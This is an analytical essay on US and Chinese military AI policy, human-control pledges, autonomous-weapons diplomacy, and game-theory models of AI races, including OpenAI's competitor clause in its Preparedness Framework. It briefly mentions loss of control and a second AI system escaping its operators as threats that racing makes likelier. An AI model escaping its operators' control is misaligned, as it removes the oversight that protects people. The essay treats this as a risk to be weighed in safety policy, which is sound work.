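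Jaehwan Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles by keyword. The number that said a human commander has the final say over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while the newspaper's articles on AI rose from 967 to 2,513. The share of AI articles containing the assertion thus rose from about 5 percent to 6 percent. The PLA has kept repeating the principle as its interest in AI has grown, but has not put much more emphasis on it.

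Lim treats the articles as evidence of the institution's commitments and does not claim they reveal officers' private beliefs. Officers also have a professional interest in the principle of human control, because a machine that could command would make them less important. This self-interest makes the articles weaker evidence that officers support the principle out of conscience, but it gives some powerful people a reason to defend it.

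Xi may want the opposite. He chairs the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces, and by January 2026 five of the six officers he had appointed to it in 2022 were gone. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. Lim argues that the purges will make such software worse, because an officer who has watched his superiors disappear may exaggerate his unit's readiness, and a planning system will then learn from his false report. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 condemned "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that officers falsify reports. But Lim found no *PLA Daily* article connecting political pressure on officers to bad data in military AI.

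This is more like Chernobyl than a deliberate gamble, because the people relying on the system may not know about its main defect. The problem is worst in software that depends on officers' reports. A drone that recognises ships from camera images is much less exposed to it.

All this writing reveals little about what the PLA does in practice. Bresnick notes that many of the writers are outside the PLA, that those inside it may not know about its newest systems, and that anyone who did know would be unlikely to publish. Censors may also have removed the harshest criticism. NBR's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* states that outsiders cannot accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces. Chinese officers may also have to profess support for human control, as Soviet officers had to profess a belief in victory.

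### Speed against risk in Washington

The US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a much blunter memorandum, which its secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 9 January. The memorandum describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells the department to treat "the risks of not moving fast enough" as greater than those of "imperfect alignment".

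The memorandum does not define "alignment". An AI researcher would take it to mean that a system does what its makers intend, but officials also use the word for agreement between offices, which fits a passage about bureaucratic delay. Other passages are clearer. Hegseth tells officials to remove "blockers" to rapid fielding in areas including "test and evaluation and certification". He creates a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. One of his seven priority projects would use AI agents for tasks ranging from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

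In the strategy, Hegseth plainly tells his subordinates to accept more risk for the sake of speed, though it leaves legal requirements in place and contains no instruction to let machines kill without human approval. Faster testing is not necessarily worse, and he also asks for continuous field trials. Still, Pipes would have quoted such an order from a Soviet defence minister as proof of recklessness.

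American practice may be slower than the memorandum suggests, and the memorandum may urge speed partly because the department usually moves slowly. Estes says that most military AI programmes get stuck between prototype and trusted use because they lack clean data, clear authority and secure systems. According to The Cipher Brief, the military can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons.

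Still, the pressure for speed continued. In June Trump directed the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In September Hegseth announced plans for a twelfth combatant command, devoted to autonomous warfare (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). By 2 December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for organising the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

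The Pentagon also punished Anthropic for refusing to waive its restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. It declared the company a supply-chain risk, which it had never done to an American firm, and Anthropic sued. The January strategy had already ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts, so the department may have had no particular weapon in mind and simply objected to a company setting its rules. No similar dispute between a Chinese company and the PLA is publicly known. Chinese companies might not refuse, or it could be that nobody is allowed to report it when they do.

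### Nuclear weapons and "major military actions"

The clearest agreement between the United States and China is about nuclear weapons. When Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they agreed that "human beings and not artificial intelligence" should decide whether to use them, according to The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025).

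Both leaders gave up little by promising to keep nuclear launch decisions in human hands, because a machine that could launch on its own would take away power that each wants to keep. Soviet leaders guarded their warheads for much the same reason. The promise also covers only the final decision, so both countries can still use AI to detect an attack or recommend a response. In a paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Yuan (2026) reviews China's interest in AI for nuclear command and communications, military decision-making and autonomous nuclear weapons systems. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov rejected a false satellite warning of American missiles. Human control protects against such false alarms only if the person deciding has the time, knowledge and authority to reject a machine's warning.

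The understanding of November 2026 is broader and vaguer. Treasury Secretary Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the same interview he put it more narrowly, saying that no major operation should be launched without a human being involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Under that version, a general could order an attack and leave a thousand drones to choose their own targets. China's summary of the meeting says only that AI should stay under human control. Neither government has explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Thorbecke calls the agreement "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation.

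Even a sincere promise to keep humans involved may provide little oversight when software works fast. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said a DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. Reuters could not verify this. If it is true, an officer who wants to benefit from that speed has to approve the result without checking most of it.

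### Positions on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have argued for years over whether to restrict autonomous weapons by treaty. In November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged a conference of more than 120 countries to move towards negotiating binding rules with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had just celebrated a large majority for a General Assembly resolution on the subject (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The conference settled for a commitment, weakened by Russian opposition, to develop rules by 2028 (Associated Press, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*). CNA's version of the story also names the United States as an opponent and says the agreement leaves open whether future rules will be binding.

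China sounds more willing to restrict military AI. The Star describes it as a strong advocate of regulation, and it has submitted papers to the United Nations that stress human control. But in a 2022 paper it defined unacceptable weapons so narrowly that the definition hardly covers anything an army would want. Among other things, a weapon would have to act without human control throughout its mission and be impossible to switch off once started. A drone that picks its own targets but can be recalled would not be banned. The United States has trouble with definitions as well. Tan (2026) says in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, even as the Pentagon pushes to put AI into weapons.

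The separate summits on responsible military AI produce only voluntary promises, and neither the United States nor China has endorsed them consistently. Both endorsed the call to action from the first summit, held at The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed the Seoul document in 2024, but China did not. Neither endorsed the declaration at A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

These positions also reflect who expects to gain from a restriction. Chinese experts generally think that American military AI is ahead, according to a CSET study of their writing, so limits that slowed the leader would benefit China. The United States has the opposite incentive. China's support for regulation and American opposition to it are therefore weak evidence of how much either country cares about safety.

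### Willingness, means or disclosure?

The public evidence does not show that China is more willing than the United States to field unreliable weapons. Both armed forces want AI to speed up targeting, both are preparing for jammed communications, and both say that people will still make the most important decisions. The United States has more explicitly stated a preference for speed over assurance, but the PLA may have secret orders that favor speed just as strongly, so this does not show that the United States is more reckless.

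There is better evidence that the two sides differ in their means of making weapons safe than in their caution. Chinese specialists complain of missing test standards, poor data and fragile communications, and the purges have removed experienced commanders and given the others reasons to lie. The Americans have some of the same problems, and Bresnick did not compare the two systematically. But the PLA has the further problem that it cannot discuss in its own newspaper what the purges do to its data. Its weapons could be less reliable than American ones even if its commanders were equally cautious. That would be weak safety practice, but it would not give China the advantage that the race claim predicts, because a fast weapon that misidentifies its targets can lose a battle.

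The most visible difference between the two sides is how much they disclose, and it distorts comparison in both directions. Anyone can read Hegseth's order to remove obstacles to fielding AI and follow Anthropic's lawsuit. The PLA publishes assurances about human commanders but keeps its test results secret. Americans have good reason to distrust those assurances, but they can't infer from the secrecy that the PLA's safeguards are weaker than their own.

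## When a wrong belief about a rival makes one's own conduct less safe

If an American official misjudges how readily China cuts safety corners, the error does harm only when it changes what the United States does. A small game with invented payoffs shows when that happens.

Each side is either careful, which means keeping the safeguards and delays needed for known risks, or fast, which means dropping them to save time. Each number is the value of an outcome to the United States.

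| | China careful | China fast |
|---|---|---|
| United States careful | 8 | 1 |
| United States fast | 6 | 2 |

The United States does best if it and China are both careful. It does less well if it alone hurries, because it gets ahead but risks an accident with its own system. If both hurry, either could have an accident. If only China hurries, the United States falls behind and still faces the danger from China's system.

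Let *p* be the chance that China goes fast. Being careful is then worth

8(1 − *p*) + *p* = 8 − 7*p*,

and going fast is worth

6(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 6 − 4*p*.

Care is the better choice as long as *p*, the probability that the rival cuts corners, is below two-thirds. If *p* is actually 0.5, care is worth 4.5 and speed 4.0. An official who believes that *p* is 0.8 will calculate that care is worth 2.4 and speed 2.8, and will drop the safeguards even though keeping them is the better choice.

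A larger error can do less damage. An official who puts *p* at 0.6 when it is really 0.1 is further from the truth, but still chooses care and loses nothing. Underestimating China's haste can also reduce the payoff. An official who puts *p* at 0.5 when it is really 0.8 stays careful and gets 2.4 instead of 2.8. With these payoffs, overestimating can lose the official at most 2 points and underestimating at most 1.

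### When the payoffs decide the matter

If the value of getting ahead alone rises from 6 to 9, speed is worth 9 − 7*p*, one point more than care whatever China does. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" is this kind of claim about the value of getting ahead, and anyone who takes it literally has no need to estimate *p*. Suppose instead that getting ahead alone is still worth 6, but the value of both sides hurrying falls from 2 to 0, perhaps because this would probably end in a loss of control. Speed is then worth 6 − 6*p*, and care is better by at least one point at every *p*.

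Other changes only move the threshold. If falling behind a hasty China would be a catastrophe worth −10 instead of 1, an official should prepare for the worst and go fast as soon as *p* passes one-seventh.

Two officials can therefore agree or disagree about policy whether or not they share an estimate of China. Americans argue a lot about how careless China is but often leave the payoffs unstated, even though a disagreement over the 6 or the 2 can matter more. A company's payoffs may also differ from its country's, because its investors keep the profit from winning a market but share the damage from an accident with everyone else.

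The game so far assumes that China's choice does not depend on America's, but people dispute this. If, as the spiral model would predict, China goes fast with probability 0.5 when the United States is careful and 0.8 when it is not, care is worth 4.5 and speed 2.8. Under the deterrence model, restraint tempts China to pull ahead. With the two probabilities swapped, care is worth 2.4 and speed 4.0. An official could therefore know exactly how often Chinese companies hurry today and still choose badly by misjudging how China would respond.

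### When both sides believe the worst

If China has the same payoffs and the same belief, both governments will rush. Each would be careful if it thought the other probably would be, but each puts the chance that the other will rush at 0.8. Each therefore gets 2 points, when both could have had 8 by being careful. Each then sees the other rushing and concludes that it was right. Its belief now correctly predicts what the rival does but is still wrong about the reason, which is that the rival expects it to rush too.

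A false belief can also do damage without coming true. The American germ weapons programme had ended, but Soviet officials were convinced that it continued in secret, and this may have led them to expand their own.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) replaced the choice between careful and fast with a sliding scale. Each team in the model has a random ability to build AI, between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. When *e* is 1, the rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

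Suppose that no team knows how able anyone is, itself included. A team that trims its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing (1 − *e*)*s*, so each extra win brings a gain of *es*. Against that, the team adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is one in *n* if there are *n* teams. The gain and the loss balance when

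*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk altogether.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know least. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

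| | No abilities known | Each team knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *μ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *μ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to skip safety precautions, and so does a leader who knows that a rival is close behind. A higher *μ* lowers the risk because ability then matters more and skipping safety matters less.

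These results assume that each team correctly predicts how careful the other will be. In the first case in the table, teams that do so both choose a safety of 0.5. Suppose each instead expects the other to choose 0.2. A team that expects a low figure *t* does best by choosing (1 + *t*)/3, so both choose 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 60 percent. Underestimating a rival's safety makes each team less careful, but its own safety falls by only a third of the gap between 0.5 and the figure it expected.

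If the teams can then see each other's safety levels, they will find 0.4 instead of the 0.2 they feared, and both will move back towards 0.5. In the game where each side could only be careful or fast, watching the rival confirmed the fear, because neither side could gain by becoming careful alone. Whether a false belief corrects itself therefore depends on whether each side can see that the other is partly careful and has a reason to respond by taking more care.

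In this highly simplified model, one team wins everything in a single step, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Real companies release many systems, and several could be dangerous at once.

### Luck, knowledge and an autocratic rival

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) presents a version for two states in which luck also matters. The state with the better performance is more likely to win, but not certain to. A number *m*, called decisiveness, sets how much a performance lead raises the chance of winning. With a lead of 0.1, that chance is 62 percent when *m* is 5 and 99 percent when *m* is 50. Cutting corners helps a state more in a more decisive race, so the risk of disaster usually rises with *m*.

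Decisiveness also determines whether the race is safer when states know each other's abilities. It is safer when *m* is low, because states that find themselves far apart compete less. When *m* is high, this knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because states that find themselves nearly level cut safety drastically. In a simulation with high enmity, the effect reversed at an *m* of about 6.

In one extension of the model, which bears directly on China, a state that cares less about disasters chooses less safety, and a democracy facing such a rival also chooses less than it would against another democracy. The democracy responds to its belief about the rival, so a false belief that the rival is callous would have the same effect. To support the idea that autocracies care less about disasters, the paper cites research on military casualties, which is weak evidence for a claim about laboratory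 accidents. In another extension, where the loser's system can also cause a disaster, both states invest less in safety because each depends partly on the other's precautions and gets only part of the benefit of its own.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the missile gap to illustrate what misjudging a rival can do, arguing that Khrushchev's boasts made the Americans rush. But by the paper's own figures, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles in 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Most of the build-up came after the United States learned of its mistake. The false belief may have started programmes that were then hard to cancel, but it cannot explain the whole build-up.

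### How people judge rivals in experiments

The states in these models calculate well, but people in experiments often do not, and asking them to consider the other side's point of view can make matters worse.

*Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, 2024) reports matching survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. In a security dilemma, which underlies the spiral model, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another. People in both countries thought in ways that would produce this dilemma, and Chinese respondents did so more strongly. In the experiments, taking the other country's perspective, a remedy many scholars recommend, changed the policies respondents preferred, but often towards escalation. According to a summary of Quek's research on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, the remedy can backfire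 when people see a threat to their identity or goals.

The exercise did not necessarily make people less accurate. An American who imagines how chip controls look from Beijing may conclude, perhaps rightly, that Beijing has strong reasons to race.

Abbe's (2026) review of research on how Americans and East Asians perceive competitors describes a similar pattern in games. Students in Zhejiang province who considered their partner's perspective sent the partner more money in a cooperative game and less in a competitive one. But in a simulated arms race with Canadian participants, pairs gained more together and had more peaceful outcomes when both people took each other's perspective.

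Reminding people of reassuring facts does not seem to help much either. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to think about trade ties, nuclear weapons, the difference between offensive and defensive arms, or the fact that the other side feels threatened too. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. Costly gestures may also achieve less than the people making them expect. In one of Quek's earlier experiments, determined players paid to show their resolve, but their opponents did not back down as the players expected. An American company that gives up revenue to slow down might likewise overestimate how much this impresses Beijing.

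Members of the public do not set AI policy, but Kertzer's analysis of 162 paired experimental treatments found that political scientists had exaggerated how differently elites and ordinary people decide. Officials also work in groups, which may add to the problem. In an experiment by Kertzer and three colleagues, groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less when new information arrived.

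Career pressure can lead officials to state higher estimates than they privately hold. For example, someone who privately puts *p* at 0.5 may find it safer to say 0.8. In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) interviewed more than 50 people in Washington's foreign policy community and surveyed nearly 500 American professionals in the field. They found that opinions on China varied, but many participants described groupthink or "hawkflation", and about a quarter of those surveyed reported professional pressure.

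None of these experiments examined how often Chinese companies skip safety tests, so they can't show that Americans overestimate *p*. But they suggest that an inflated estimate would persist despite a lot of contrary evidence.

### A safety rule that depends on competitors

A judgment about a rival can also enter a company's safety rules directly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company assesses and limits the most serious risks from its models. Under the April 2025 version, if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements (Fortune, 2025). It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

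The clause is narrower than the race claim because only an actual release can trigger it, not a general belief that China is reckless. But OpenAI itself decides whether a system is high-risk and whether the other developer's safeguards are comparable. American testers easily found a Chinese model that complied with most malicious requests, so the judgment about whether a system is high-risk would probably matter more.

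Such a clause makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already download a dangerous model, restricting access to a second one protects people less. This reasoning fails for loss of control, because a second system that escapes its operators is a second danger. And if every company adopted the clause, the others would measure their own safeguards against those of the least careful company.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it had dealt with the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident and had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both as the background to stronger monitoring, security and alignment work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is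 rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was also rewriting the framework. The rewrite may have changed the clause on competitors. OpenAI tightened its safeguards that summer because of its own accident and its own model, regardless of what its rivals were doing.

OpenAI has since proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground. Shared limits address the same worry as the 2025 clause, but they would hold every company to a common standard instead of letting one company's carelessness excuse another's.

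### Race talk and the replies to its critics

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. Such talk creates urgency that leaves little room for discussing how to make AI beneficial, and it may frighten other countries into starting a real race, which would tempt developers to cut corners on safety and could lead to conflict. They also worried about how much power the winner would have.

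In the game, race talk raises each side's estimate of *p* and, by describing the prize as decisive, raises the 6. The size of this effect is hard to measure, because Beijing has had American export controls to react to as well as American speeches, and it might have pushed AI just as hard if nobody in Washington had used the word "race".

Defenders of the darker view of China reply that underestimating a reckless rival is also dangerous. Abbe notes that bias against outsiders is common across cultures, and that mistaking a hostile group for a friendly one can do far more harm than the opposite mistake. This is a good reason to take precautions that are safe in themselves, but a weaker reason to drop safeguards, because a country that hurries to escape an imagined danger may create a real one. Even when the suspicion is correct, speed need not be the right response. The West badly underestimated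 the Soviet germ weapons programme, but a better estimate would have been a reason to demand inspections and prepare medical defences rather than to resume making anthrax.

A second reply is that a lead gives a developer time to work on safety, and the race models partly support it. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, when both teams know each other's abilities, the leader's safety is its lead divided by its enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A larger lead therefore makes the leader more careful, as Amodei expects. But if chip controls increased the lead from 0.3 to 0.4 and enmity from 0.6 to 0.8, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5.

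In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a follower in a race that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. When hostility is intense, a wider gap raises the risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this work. A policy of widening the lead therefore needs a way to keep hostility down.

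A simpler reply to both camps is the estimate by Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, that the proposed safety rules would set the United States back only 1 or 2 percent. Some safeguards are more burdensome, and Constantin estimates the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. Yet even if every American company had that overhead on all its computing, a tenfold advantage over China would shrink only to about eightfold.

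If care takes so few resources, a careful country barely falls behind a hasty one, and the game's payoff of 1 for being careful against a hasty rival is too low. If that payoff is 2.5, care is better than speed at every value of *p*. The United States may therefore not need to determine how reckless China is to decide on testing, monitoring and reporting. This doesn't apply to a one-sided pause of a year, which would probably last longer than the American lead.

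### What verification would change

Inspections can make care the better choice without changing anyone's opinion of China. Suppose that inspectors have a probability *q* of detecting Chinese haste early enough for the United States to speed up too and get 2 points instead of 1. With the original payoffs, care is then better as long as

*p* < 2/(3 − *q*).

With no inspections, the limit is two-thirds, as before. If *q* is 0.6, the limit rises to 0.83, so the official who believes *p* is 0.8 stays careful.

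Detection also makes cheating less attractive. In the version of the game where getting ahead alone is worth 9 points, each side would rather cheat than keep an agreement. If the other side finds out with probability *q* and immediately speeds up, cheating is worth 9 − 7*q* on average, which is less than the 8 points from mutual care once *q* exceeds one-seventh. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that discovery wipes out the cheat's whole advantage. A company that had trained a model in secret for six months would keep some of its lead. *q* may also be close to zero now because, as the Fudan scholars object, no independent body exists to check private data centres.

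The effect of inspections also depends on what the inspectors publish. Evidence that a rival tests its models and obeys agreed limits should lower *p*. But if inspectors also publish how capable those models are, two countries could learn that they are level, which Emery-Xu and colleagues find dangerous in a decisive race. OpenAI has published its record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and proposes using it with other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Companies need a measure like this to follow the same limits, but each would also learn from it how close its rivals were.

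People may cooperate too little even when cooperating would benefit them. Brandon Yoder and Kyle Haynes tested reassurance between distrustful players in a laboratory game. The players cooperated less than theory predicted, and their cooperation depended strongly on how much they trusted each other at the start. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore be more likely to last if each government gained from keeping it.

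*The IAEA Solution*, a model by Stafford and Trager, describes such a bargain. The follower gives up one kind of technology in exchange for access to the leader's other discoveries. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too wide nor too narrow. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly gives countries that forgo nuclear weapons access to peaceful nuclear technology. Amodei's pacing proposal would keep the export controls on chips, so it offers China much less for holding back.
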